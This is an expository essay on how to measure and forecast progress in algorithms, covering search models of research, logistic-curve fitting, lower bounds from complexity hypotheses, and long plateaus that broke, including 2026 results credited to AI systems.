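The geometric mean's gains shrink steadily, from 16-fold in the first decade to about fivefold in the second and only 1.4-fold in the fifth. Its curve looks smooth because each jump raises it by only 7%. Every new algorithm brought a thousandfold improvement, but someone who saw only this curve might conclude that the improvements were getting smaller. The arithmetic mean reaches 401 in the first decade and then little more than doubles over the next four. The median jumps once, in the second decade, and then stays flat, although 36 of the families have yet to improve at the end of that decade.

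These summaries are all valid, but they serve different purposes. The geometric mean suits a user who has many kinds of problems and cares equally about a given percentage gain on each. The median describes a typical family. Measuring the size of the jumps requires looking at the families separately.

### Problem size and the height of a step

Even for a single new algorithm, the size of the jump depends on the input. In nearest-neighbour search, Sherry and Thompson's gains of 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million match a move from n steps to log₂ n, which is an improvement of n / log₂ n:

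- At n = 100, log₂ n is about 6.6, and 100 / 6.6 is about 15.
- At n = 100 million, log₂ n is about 26.6, and 100 million / 26.6 is about 3.8 million.

The algorithms and their dates are the same in both cases, but the improvement is 1.2 orders of magnitude in the first and 6.6 in the second. On a chart that also shows hardware progress, the new algorithm might be barely noticeable for a small database, but for a large one it would outweigh decades of faster processors.

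Input size also affects how much smaller later jumps look than earlier ones. At n = 1 million, the three improvements in the maximum subarray problem are 6, 4.7 and 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the first is more than four times the last. At n = 100 they are 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the first is about two and a half times the last. A forecaster who took shrinking jumps as a sign of approaching limits would therefore see a much stronger sign on large inputs than on small ones, from the same three discoveries.

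Progress can be measured by the time a new algorithm saves on an input of fixed size, or by how much larger an input it can handle in a fixed time. Sherry and Thompson considered the second measure but decided against it because it requires assumptions about how much computing power is available. The two measures can give vastly different results. Suppose a computer can carry out a trillion steps. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps can then handle inputs up to about n = 40. A new algorithm that needs n³ steps raises that limit to n = 10,000, a gain of 250 times. At n = 40, the new algorithm is about 17 million times faster.

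### Slowing on one scale, speeding up on another

After choosing what to measure, one must also choose a scale. Grace points out that progress which slows on one scale always accelerates on some other. In chess, one of her examples, a program has to run six times faster, by one estimate, to look one level deeper into the tree of possible moves. By a rule of thumb among chess enthusiasts, each doubling of processor speed adds about 60 Elo points. Ten doublings would then let a program examine about 1,000 times as many positions, but look only about four levels deeper and gain about 600 points. If speed doubled every year, the number of positions would grow exponentially while depth and rating rose linearly.

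The choice matters most for Grace's finding on machine learning, where gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply. A translation program might get 90% of sentences right, then 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75%, at equal intervals. Its gains in percentage points halve each time, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. But its share of mistakes also halves, so progress is steady on a logarithmic scale of errors. And the number of sentences per mistake grows faster and faster, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. Which measure matters depends on how the program is used. For someone who has to correct every mistake by hand, each improvement saves less work than the one before. Someone who needs a long document with no mistakes may get little benefit until the last improvement.

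Changing the scale cannot remove a plateau. If a family's running time has not changed since 1982, neither has its logarithm or its inverse. Rescaling affects whether later jumps look smaller than earlier ones, but the jumps and the waits between them remain. One can remove them only by measuring something else, such as practical speed instead of time complexity, or by combining many histories into one.

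### Measuring a jump in years of progress

One way to compare jumps in very different quantities is to express them in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and other researchers last substantially updated in 2020, did this for 38 trends in technology, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives. The size of a jump is

(new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the previous value.

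AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. If a trend rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and a new development takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers compare the new value with what exponential growth would have given. They count jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large.

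The investigation found 88 substantial jumps across 20 of the 38 trends, and 15 trends had at least one large jump. The researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and only ten events produced one that was both clear and large. On average, these jumps account for 14% of a trend's total progress. Because the team deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped, the share in technology as a whole is probably lower.

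AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no substantial jump in the computer chess record it examined between 1984 and 2018. It puts the 2008 jump at four years of earlier progress, and part of that jump came from new hardware that the rating list introduced at the same time. The 2008 jump therefore dominates a chart that starts in 2006 but is a small departure from the trend since 1984.

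The results depend heavily on which trend the researchers assume. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The choice of quantity matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per unit of weight, but there is no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective.

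A more basic limitation for algorithms is that the measure subtracts the years since the previous value, so progress that catches up with the trend after a plateau does not count as a jump. Suppose a family of algorithms becomes ten times faster exactly once every 20 years. Each improvement equals 20 years of earlier progress, and 20 years have passed since the last one, so the size of every jump is zero. All the progress comes in steps, yet the measure finds no discontinuities. It can usefully detect whether a development came much earlier than the trend predicted, but not whether progress comes in steps.

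The method also needs at least two earlier values to define a trend. It cannot measure the size of the jump in a family with only one improvement, because the original algorithm provides the only earlier value. This excludes many of the jumps in Sherry and Thompson's catalog, including some of the largest.

### Matching the measure to the forecast

The best measure is the quantity you intend to forecast. A delivery company that wants to know how quickly it will be able to plan routes in five years should track solving times on problems like its own, at the sizes it expects to have. It should track the hardest problems separately, because an average can hide a step from unsolvable to solved. The company would learn little from time complexity, since its software could become 50 times faster while the time complexity stayed the same. But a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large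 theoretical jump is still possible for a problem should use time complexity, because a lower bound can show how much improvement remains.

A cryptographer choosing the length of a key needs to know the largest number that someone could factor for a fixed cost, because a key is safe only if it is too long to break at a price an attacker would pay. The record for the largest number ever factored is easier to find, but it also rises when people spend more on computing. For the cost of training a language model, the corresponding measure is the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, compared with the computation a reference algorithm needs.

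Often the only long record is in some other unit, so the forecaster has to convert it before judging its shape, and the conversion may be uncertain. A steady rise of 50 Elo points a year looks linear, but if each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points, it is equivalent to running the same program on a processor that doubles in speed about every 14 months. Early experiments on chess programs found that extra speed brought smaller rating gains as the programs grew stronger. If that still holds, the same steady rise would mean that equivalent speed was growing faster than exponentially.

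## Testing the shape: are gains getting smaller or only rarer?

The catalog's counts show that improvements have become rarer, but not whether they have also become smaller. A simple model of research as random search helps explain what else to look for.

### Research as a search for records

Suppose each research attempt produces one idea, whose quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Quality here means x, the logarithm of efficiency. Researchers use the best idea so far, which means progress happens only when a new idea sets a record.

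The chance of a record is the same for every continuous distribution. After n attempts, the next one brings the number of draws to n + 1, and each of them is equally likely to be the best. The newest is therefore a record with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 1/n. Adding up the chances for every attempt so far gives the expected number of records, counting the first idea as one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

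Doubling the total number of attempts adds about 0.7 new records on average, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

The size of the gains does depend on the distribution. Suppose first that x has an exponential tail, so that the chance of an idea better than q is exp(−q/a). If the best idea so far has quality b, the chance that a record beats it by more than s is

exp(−(b + s)/a) / exp(−b/a) = exp(−s/a).

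The current best, b, cancels out. Every record adds a on average, however far the field has already come, and x has no ceiling.

Now suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum K. The first n ideas divide this range into n + 1 intervals of equal expected length, so the expected gap between the best idea and K is K/(n + 1). A new record is equally likely to land anywhere in that gap, so it closes half of it on average, and gains shrink as the gap does.

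| Attempts so far | Expected records so far | Chance that the next attempt is a record | Average gain from such a record, exponential tail | Expected gap to the ceiling, uniform draws | Average gain from such a record, uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.1% | a | 9.1% of K | 8.3% of K |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.99% | a | 0.99% of K | 0.98% of K |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.10% | a | 0.10% of K | 0.10% of K |

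(The average gain in the last column is K/(n + 2), which is more than half the expected gap, because records are more likely in searches where the gap happens to be wide.)

If effort is steady, improvements become rarer at the same rate with or without a ceiling, so only their sizes can show whether there is one. The falling share of algorithm families that improve in each decade therefore fits either case.

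The number of improvements in the catalog is also roughly what the model predicts. Sherry and Thompson list an average of eight algorithms per family. Eight random draws would give about 1.7 improvements on the first algorithm, and the actual average is 1.44. The comparison is crude and the close match could be a coincidence, because failed attempts mostly go unpublished and many algorithms tie with the best one, which the model doesn't allow.

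Gains can also shrink when there is no ceiling, though perhaps much more slowly. If x follows a normal distribution, the average record beats the previous one by about 0.52 standard deviations after 10 attempts, 0.36 after 100 and 0.29 after 1,000. With uniform draws, the gains shrink more than 80-fold over the same range.

### Growing effort and the size of ideas

Economists have used this model to explain why research seems to need more and more people. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, sought to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique. As techniques improve, such ideas get harder to find, so it takes more researchers to produce the same number of patents.

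An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), derives the 1/n rule and shows that steady growth requires quality to follow a Pareto distribution, meaning that the logarithm of quality has an exponential tail. The average patent remains the same percentage improvement only under that distribution.

*Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, gives the size and frequency of the steps. If θ is the exponent of the Pareto distribution, the average improvement is 1/(θ − 1), or 50% for θ = 3. The chance that an idea succeeds falls with the θ-th power of the current level, so for θ = 3, success becomes one-eighth as likely each time the level doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades to zero even though the average step stays at 50%.

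Growing effort can offset this. If the total number of attempts grows by 3% a year, records arrive at a steady rate of about one every 33 years. The path of x then depends on the distribution. With an exponential tail, x rises along a straight line on average. With uniform draws, the expected best after n attempts is Kn/(n + 1), and if n grows as exp(gt)/A, this becomes

K / (1 + A·exp(−gt)),

which is exactly the logistic curve. Smooth deceleration is therefore the average result of a search with a hard maximum and exponentially growing effort. If effort is constant, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the final approach to the ceiling is much slower than on a logistic curve.

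The evidence that real ideas follow Kortum's pattern is mixed. When Kortum set the step size to match econometric estimates, industrial research explained only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) also points out that patenting did not stay constant. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but the US Patent Office granted 390,000 in 2019, 186,000 of them for inventions of US origin. In Kortum's model, a rise like this should have made the economy grow about eight times faster, which didn't happen.

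Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. But a team of economists used the text of patents to identify breakthroughs, and their count rose more than 20-fold over the 20th century. Jones concludes that the typical new idea is only slightly better than the previous best, and that growth continues because researchers find more and more of these ideas. Gains would then be smaller but more frequent, the reverse of step-like exhaustion. This evidence covers the whole economy, though, and Jones acknowledges that good measures of innovation don't exist.

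### Designs with interlocking parts

Most technologies have many parts, and improving one can make another worse. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) adds these interactions to the search model. It begins with a single part, whose cost is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. After t attempts, the expected cost of the best version is 1/(1 + t), the same formula given above for the gap to the ceiling. Each success halves the cost on average, so the savings in money keep shrinking.

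On a logarithmic scale, though, the same gains do not shrink. If cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the logarithm of efficiency (the inverse of cost) has an exponential tail, and every record adds the same amount on average. Efficiency could rise forever in this case because the minimum cost is zero. An algorithm usually has a minimum cost above zero because it has to read its input, so its gains must eventually shrink on both scales.

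In the full model, changing one part affects d parts, including itself, and designers accept the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls. If the costs of single parts are uniformly distributed, the chance of success is proportional to the d-th power of that combined cost. When d is 4, halving the combined cost makes the next success 16 times less likely. When d is 3 for every part, doubling the number of attempts lowers the average cost by about 20%, a common figure in manufacturing. If each part affects only itself, doubling the attempts halves the cost.

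Progress is uneven when some parts are much harder to improve than others. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts. In one design, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because improvements to those four averaged out. In another, a single part was much slower to improve than the rest and came to dominate the cost. Its cost fell in large drops at irregular intervals, with long waits until an attempt improved the slowest part.

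This may help explain why mixed-integer programming software improved fairly smoothly while textbook algorithm families improved in jumps. The software's speed depends on many techniques, while an algorithm's time complexity depends only on its slowest step. If one step takes n² operations and another takes n log n, speeding up the second leaves the time complexity at n². But McNerney and colleagues did not study algorithms, and they only propose ways to test their model on real designs.

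### What the search models omit

In the basic model, a success doesn't help researchers find the next one. *Innovation as a search process* shows that if each success instead raises the quality of later ideas in proportion, a fixed number of researchers can produce records at a constant rate forever. Ideas can also be combined. Jones counts possible recipes by supposing that each ingredient is either in or out, which gives 1,024 recipes for 10 ingredients and more than a million for 20. Most combinations are useless, but new ones can appear faster than researchers try them.

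Techniques can also come from other fields. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes McNerney's models and their predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. In algorithms, dynamic programming was two decades old when Sadashiva Godbole used it to multiply chains of matrices. The timing of such a jump depends partly on other fields, so a long run of failures on one problem is weaker evidence about the future than the 1/n rule implies.

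Changes in effort are another difficulty. Kortum assumes that researchers can't choose which product to improve, but computer scientists can leave a problem that looks finished or hopeless, so a plateau lasting years may contain very few attempts. Researchers also don't choose their attempts at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who understands science and past designs should do better than one who draws at random.

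The 1/n rule is still useful as a baseline. The mathematics magazine Plus suggests applying it to the weather. If record rainfalls and hurricanes become more common than the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … predicts, the climate is probably changing. For algorithms, more records than predicted would suggest that researchers are drawing from a better pool of ideas than before.

### Why a logistic fit cannot find its ceiling early

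The most obvious way to look for a ceiling, fitting a logistic curve to the history and reading off K, works badly while x is still small. The relative growth rate is g(1 − x/K), so at x = 5, a ceiling of 100 gives a rate of 0.95g and a ceiling of 1,000 gives 0.995g. If g is 20% a year, the forecaster has to distinguish 19% growth from 19.9%. In practice g is also unknown, and a ceiling of 100 with g at 20.9% produces almost the same growth as a ceiling of 1,000 with g at 20%.

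In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting error on simulated data. They took five points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling, and repeated the process 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was closer to the true ceiling, at 1.04, but the standard deviation rose to 0.19.

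These errors look modest partly because Sandberg and colleagues ruled out any ceiling above 2 in advance. People forecasting algorithmic progress rarely have such a limit, unless someone has proved a lower bound on the number of steps. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than one would guess from the averages.

The curve may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and bend only after that. Even unlimited, perfect data from the first half of such a curve would not help locate the ceiling.

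Fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He usually tries several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of US Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling is. They suggest treating an estimate made before the curve's midpoint as a lower limit.

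More data helps a great deal. Modis and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Modis reports that if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The 20% figure applies only if the process is logistic and stays that way.

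A forecast's confidence interval may cover errors in fitting a curve but not the possibility that it is the wrong curve, as happened with an early COVID-19 forecast. *A recursive bifurcation model for early forecasting of COVID-19 virus spread* compares several models on early data from South Korea. A simple logistic curve predicted 3,560 cases by a later date, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,126 to 4,995. The actual number was 12,051.

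If an algorithm improves only twice in forty years, most of the forty annual figures repeat the previous year's value. A fitting program that treats them as independent will give far too narrow a margin of error for the ceiling it estimates.

### Why one family is not enough

A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, K, g and A. A family with one improvement has only two levels of performance, so many curves fit it equally well. Two improvements give three levels, which a logistic curve can often match perfectly, leaving no data to test the fit. Most families have too few improvements to be informative alone.

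The order of gains within a single family is also weak evidence of whether gains are shrinking. Even if gains have no tendency to shrink, the second of two will be smaller half the time. Three gains in decreasing order, as in the maximum subarray family, would occur by chance in one out of six families with three gains. But a small tendency for later gains to be smaller, repeated across dozens of families, would be hard to attribute to chance.

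### Pooling gains by their order

The first half of a pooled test compares each improvement with the next one in the same family, at a fixed input size, and counts how often the later gain is smaller. The search model predicts what the count should be. With an exponential tail, the later gain is smaller in 50% of pairs. With uniform draws below a hard maximum, it is smaller in about 69% of pairs. (Each record takes a random share of the gap that is left, and the exact figure works out at ln 2.)

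Comparing gains within families matters because the average gain across families can fall even when no family's gains shrink. Suppose ten families each make one jump of ten orders of magnitude and reach their ceiling, while ten others each make two jumps of two orders. The average gain falls from six orders on the first jump to two on the second, but only because the families with the largest first jumps never made a second.

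Counting pairs is also safer than averaging the gains, because a single move from exponential to polynomial time can produce a larger gain than all the others combined. The test should be repeated at several input sizes, since which of two gains is larger can depend on n. Suppose a family improves first by a factor of (log₂ n)² and then by a factor of √n. The gains shrink from 99-fold to 32-fold at n = 1,000, but grow from 397-fold to 1,000-fold at n = 1 million.

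For families with a known lower bound, dividing each gain by the distance to the bound just before it helps show why gains shrink. In the maximum subarray family at n = 1 million, the gains shrink, but these shares rise from 50% to 78% and then 100%. Shrinking gains with steady or rising shares suggest that researchers had little left to improve, while falling shares suggest that they were finding weaker ideas.

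### Pooling waiting times

The second half of the test groups the waits by order: from the first algorithm to the first improvement, from the first improvement to the second, and so on. It has to include waits that haven't ended. Suppose ten families had their first improvement in 1980. Four improved again after an average of five years, and the other six still hadn't by 2026. The completed waits average five years, but most of the families have waited at least 46.

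Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their solution, survival analysis, works here too. The method is to count the families that have gone a given number of years without an improvement, then find the share that improve in the following year. A family that reaches its lower bound leaves the count because it cannot improve again.

That last step helps distinguish between explanations for the slowdown since the 1970s. If the families that still have room to improve keep improving at the same rate, the slowdown came mainly from other families reaching their best possible time complexity. If their rate falls as well, either better algorithms have become harder to find or fewer people are looking for them. Counting the attempts between improvements, as well as the years, would help separate these two causes. The number of algorithms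 published for a problem in that interval is a rough substitute for the number of attempts.

Another simple check works for families with a single improvement. In a random search, as Devroye (1988) notes, the latest record is equally likely to be any of the n draws. If each family's algorithms are listed by date, the last improvements should therefore be spread evenly along the lists. Many near the start would suggest early bursts followed by exhaustion, while many near the end would suggest that ideas were getting better. The check is only approximate because ties in time complexity would push the results towards the start.

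### What the public catalog could show

Sherry and Thompson do not report gain sizes or waiting times separately for first, second, and later improvements in their main results, so those results cannot show whether gains shrank or only became rarer. Their supplementary material lists the algorithms in each family, which other researchers can use to test this.

The catalog is large enough for the test to be worthwhile. It has 163 improvements in 113 families, and each improvement after a family's first can be compared with the one before it, which gives at least 50 pairs. The later gain should be smaller in about 25 of 50 pairs if gains don't shrink, and in about 35 if draws are uniform with a hard maximum. If gains had no tendency to shrink, a count of 33 or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and a count of 28 or more 24% of the time. Pairs from the same family are not fully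 independent, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than these percentages imply.

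## Deciding whether a plateau is a pause or the end

Researchers can use a matching lower bound, but not an algorithm family's history, to tell whether the family's latest plateau will last. Liu looked for such bounds for all 113 families in Sherry and Thompson's catalog.

### How many families have reached their ceiling

Liu started from the papers that introduced each family's best algorithms and followed citations until no better lower bound turned up. Dividing the best upper bound by the best lower bound then gives the largest improvement still possible. An upper bound of n⁴ and a lower bound of n² leave a gap of n², which is 10,000 at n = 100. An upper bound of n log n and a lower bound of n leave a gap of only log n, or 6.6. Liu sorted the gaps into five categories:

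| Category | Gap between the bounds | Share of families |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | At most a constant factor | 64% (about 72 families) |
| Sublinear | Grows more slowly than n | 15% (about 17) |
| Linear | About n, give or take logarithmic factors | About 20 families together with the next category |
| Polynomial | A higher power of n | See above |
| Exponential | Upper bound slower than any polynomial, lower bound polynomial or less | 4 families |

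Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure, is probably one of the last four. Its best algorithm takes more than polynomial time, and its only listed lower bound is the time needed to read the input.

Some families' optimality is more secure than others'. Of the 50 optimal families with polynomial running times, 32 are optimal at linear time, 12 at n log n and six at n². The lower bound for the linear-time families is usually just the time needed to read the input, so no later discovery could overturn it.

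Another 22 families have exponential upper and lower bounds, and most of these lower bounds assume that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Liu counts NP-hard problems as having matching bounds, but P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for them. A new algorithm could still cut the time for an NP-hard problem from 2ⁿ to 2^√n, an enormous improvement, without contradicting P ≠ NP.

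### How much of the slowdown this explains

Liu suggests that the decline since the 1970s may be "a triumph in disguise", because researchers have found optimal algorithms for so many problems. The survey's figures allow a rough check. About a third of families improved in the 1970s. If none of them were optimal by then, 64% are now, and the rest kept improving at the same rate, the share of families improving would have fallen to about 12%. It fell to 7%, or about eight families, so optimality could explain most of the decline, but probably not all of it.

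Among families with no matching lower bound, the share that improved also seems to have fallen. It was at least 33% in the 1970s, because a family that improved could not already have had a matching lower bound. In the 2010s it was at most eight out of 41, or 20%. Some of those 41 may already have the best possible algorithm, though nobody has proved it. If at least 17 do, the share may not have fallen among families that could improve.

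### Two ends that researchers recognized late

The proof that an algorithm is as fast as possible can come years after the algorithm, as it did for matrix chain multiplication. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations. For three matrices of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, multiplying the first two and then the third takes 432 operations, while starting with the last two takes 280. Hu and Shing's algorithm, from the early 1980s, finds the best order in n log n steps. Nobody knew whether this growth rate could be improved until 1991, when Prakash Ramanan proved a matching lower bound using a related problem about dividing polygons into triangles. Another team gave a more direct proof in 1995.

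In sequence alignment, also known as edit distance, the wait was much longer. The task is to find the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. For example, one substitution turns HUMPTY into DUMPTY. Biologists use versions of the problem to compare DNA. The standard method fills in a table with the distance between every beginning of one string and every beginning of the other. Each entry follows from three neighbouring ones, so comparing two strings of length n takes about n² steps.

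Taras Vintsyuk published an n² algorithm in 1968. The best lower bound was n log n until 2015, when two teams independently derived a bound of n². For those 47 years, the record was consistent with either a finished problem or a large improvement still to come. Even the 2015 bound settles the question only if we assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

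This hypothesis is about k-SAT, a form of the SAT problem. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each offering at most k alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, is that even 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. The strong version (SETH) is that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. Under SETH, the largest possible saving in the exponent shrinks toward zero as the clauses get longer.

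A faster algorithm for edit distance would have contradicted SETH, by the following route:

1. Split a formula's N variables into two halves. Each half has about 2^(N/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting of a half, write one digit per clause: 0 if the setting already makes the clause true, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a setting of each half such that the two rows of digits never have a 1 in the same place. Together, those settings make every clause true. Finding such a pair is the orthogonal vectors problem.
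4. Encode all the rows in two long strings whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists. Their length n is about 2^(N/2), times a much smaller factor.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives the example of an edit distance algorithm that takes n^1.9 steps. It would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH for large enough k.

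SETH, which most computer scientists believed when Liu wrote in 2021, turned out to be false. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which refutes both ETH and SETH. OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

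The lower bound for sequence alignment has therefore lost its stated basis, but it could still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point about the consequences of both hypotheses. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) reports that nobody knows an exact algorithm that takes n^(2 − δ) steps for any fixed δ > 0. The argument also still works from step 3 onwards if one assumes directly that the orthogonal vectors problem takes about n² steps. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) defends lower bounds for attention, a central operation in language models, in the same way.

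Other replacements are based on SAT. The new algorithms' guarantees hold for clauses of fixed length, but the reduction to edit distance also works when clauses get longer as the formula grows. Zhou uses this to derive the quadratic bound from a hypothesis about such formulas that another team proposed in 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a version of SETH with no limit on clause length also remains open. The quadratic bound for sequence alignment is still plausible, but the case for it is weaker than in 2021. Researchers have had little time to test the hypothesis Zhou uses, and the older ones resemble an assumption that experts trusted for decades before it failed.

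The refutations do little damage to Liu's survey. About 15% of its lower bounds are conditional, and only those for sequence alignment and maximum flow depend on SETH. The other conditional bounds assume P ≠ NP, which the refutations don't affect. Brunner and colleagues also show that many bounds based on ETH still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. For example, ETH ruled out solving a certain round-trip problem on flat networks in 2^(o(√n)) steps, and the weaker hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^(0.5 − ε)) steps for every ε > 0.

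The new SAT algorithms improved on some of the 22 families that Liu treats as finished. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that neighbours differ. Two true-or-false variables can encode each point's colour, and a few four-part clauses can make each pair of neighbours differ, so the new algorithms apply directly. The same method works for four colours. Both families would stay in Liu's exponential category, which includes everything slower than polynomial, so a survey with the same categories would not show the change. For the travelling salesman problem, Computational Complexity reports no gain, because translating it into SAT adds too many variables.

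OpenAI's algorithm doesn't speed up any real calculation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out that it simply tries every combination until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Long plateaus that broke

The maximum flow problem is to find how much can travel from one point of a network to another when every link has a limited capacity. It arose from research on rail transport in the 1950s. In 1998 Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao found an algorithm that takes about m^1.5 steps on a sparse network with m links. Nobody lowered that exponent for general capacities until 2021, and then only by about 0.003. A year later, another team reached m^(1 + o(1)), which is m times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m. Any algorithm needs at least m steps, so there is hardly any room for further improvement.

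Teng explains in *Maximum Flow through a Network* that this became possible because the team accepted a number of rounds proportional to the size of the network and made each round require very little computation, instead of looking for a method that needs fewer rounds. Each round improves the flow around one cycle of links. To find good cycles quickly, the team built a data structure from low-stretch spanning trees, which connect every point while keeping most detours short. Other researchers had invented these trees decades earlier for a different purpose. Teng writes that the algorithm still has to be simplified and improved before anyone can use it in practice.

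Liu's survey, written a year before the 2022 algorithm, lists a lower bound of n² for maximum flow, assuming SETH. The paper that Liu cites is about harder variants, such as finding many flows in the same network. If the bound had applied to the standard problem, the 2022 algorithm would have refuted SETH. A forecaster who relied on Liu's entry would have ruled out such an algorithm.

Something similar happened with single-source shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest routes from one starting point to every other point. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm from the 1950s processes the points in order of distance from the start. With a data structure that Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan developed in the 1980s, it takes m + n log n steps for n points and m links. An algorithm that lists points by distance has to sort them, and comparison sorting takes n log n steps, so this running time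 looked like a natural limit for sparse networks.

The shortest-path problem requires only the distances, not the points sorted by distance. In 2025 Ran Duan and four colleagues found an algorithm that avoids fully sorting the points and takes m·(log n)^(2/3) steps on a network with n points and m connections. It handles points in batches and combines Dijkstra's approach with an older method that repeatedly updates all distances, so it has to examine only a few candidates closely at any time. The sorting bound was correct, but it applied only to algorithms that sort the points by distance. For a sparse network of a million points, the gain is a factor of 2.7 before constants, and the extra bookkeeping could easily cancel it.

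### Plateaus that AI systems broke in 2026

Computer scientists were even more confident that progress had ended on two other problems. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and textbook algorithms from around 1962 solve it in n³ steps. 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes n² steps. Researchers had sped up both by small factors but never lowered either exponent. Many assumed the exponents were final and derived lower bounds for other problems from that assumption.

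In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published the reasons he had written down two years earlier for believing the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and his own opinion. By the time he posted them, both conjectures had turned out to be wrong, as had ETH, which he had defended on the same grounds.

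Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that beats the exponents of 2 for 3SUM and 3 for all-pairs shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). It solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995, for whole numbers that are not too large. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin matrices when only some entries of the result are needed. Standard fast methods compute all N² entries. The new algorithm follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a needed entry. The needed entries happen to share many branches, so the total number of steps falls below N².

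The main ingredients were more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with a different algebraic identity and failed. So a promising route can remain untested even after many failed attempts.

There had also been a warning sign in how few comparisons 3SUM needs. Ignoring the time spent choosing comparisons, an algorithm needs only about n (log n)² of them, if each may involve sums of up to six numbers. That is far fewer than n², so the difficulty lies in choosing which comparisons to make. A similar result holds for all-pairs shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that nobody knows of one for orthogonal vectors, or for SAT with clauses of any length. This is some reason to trust the remaining hypotheses more than the ones that failed, though it is far from a proof.

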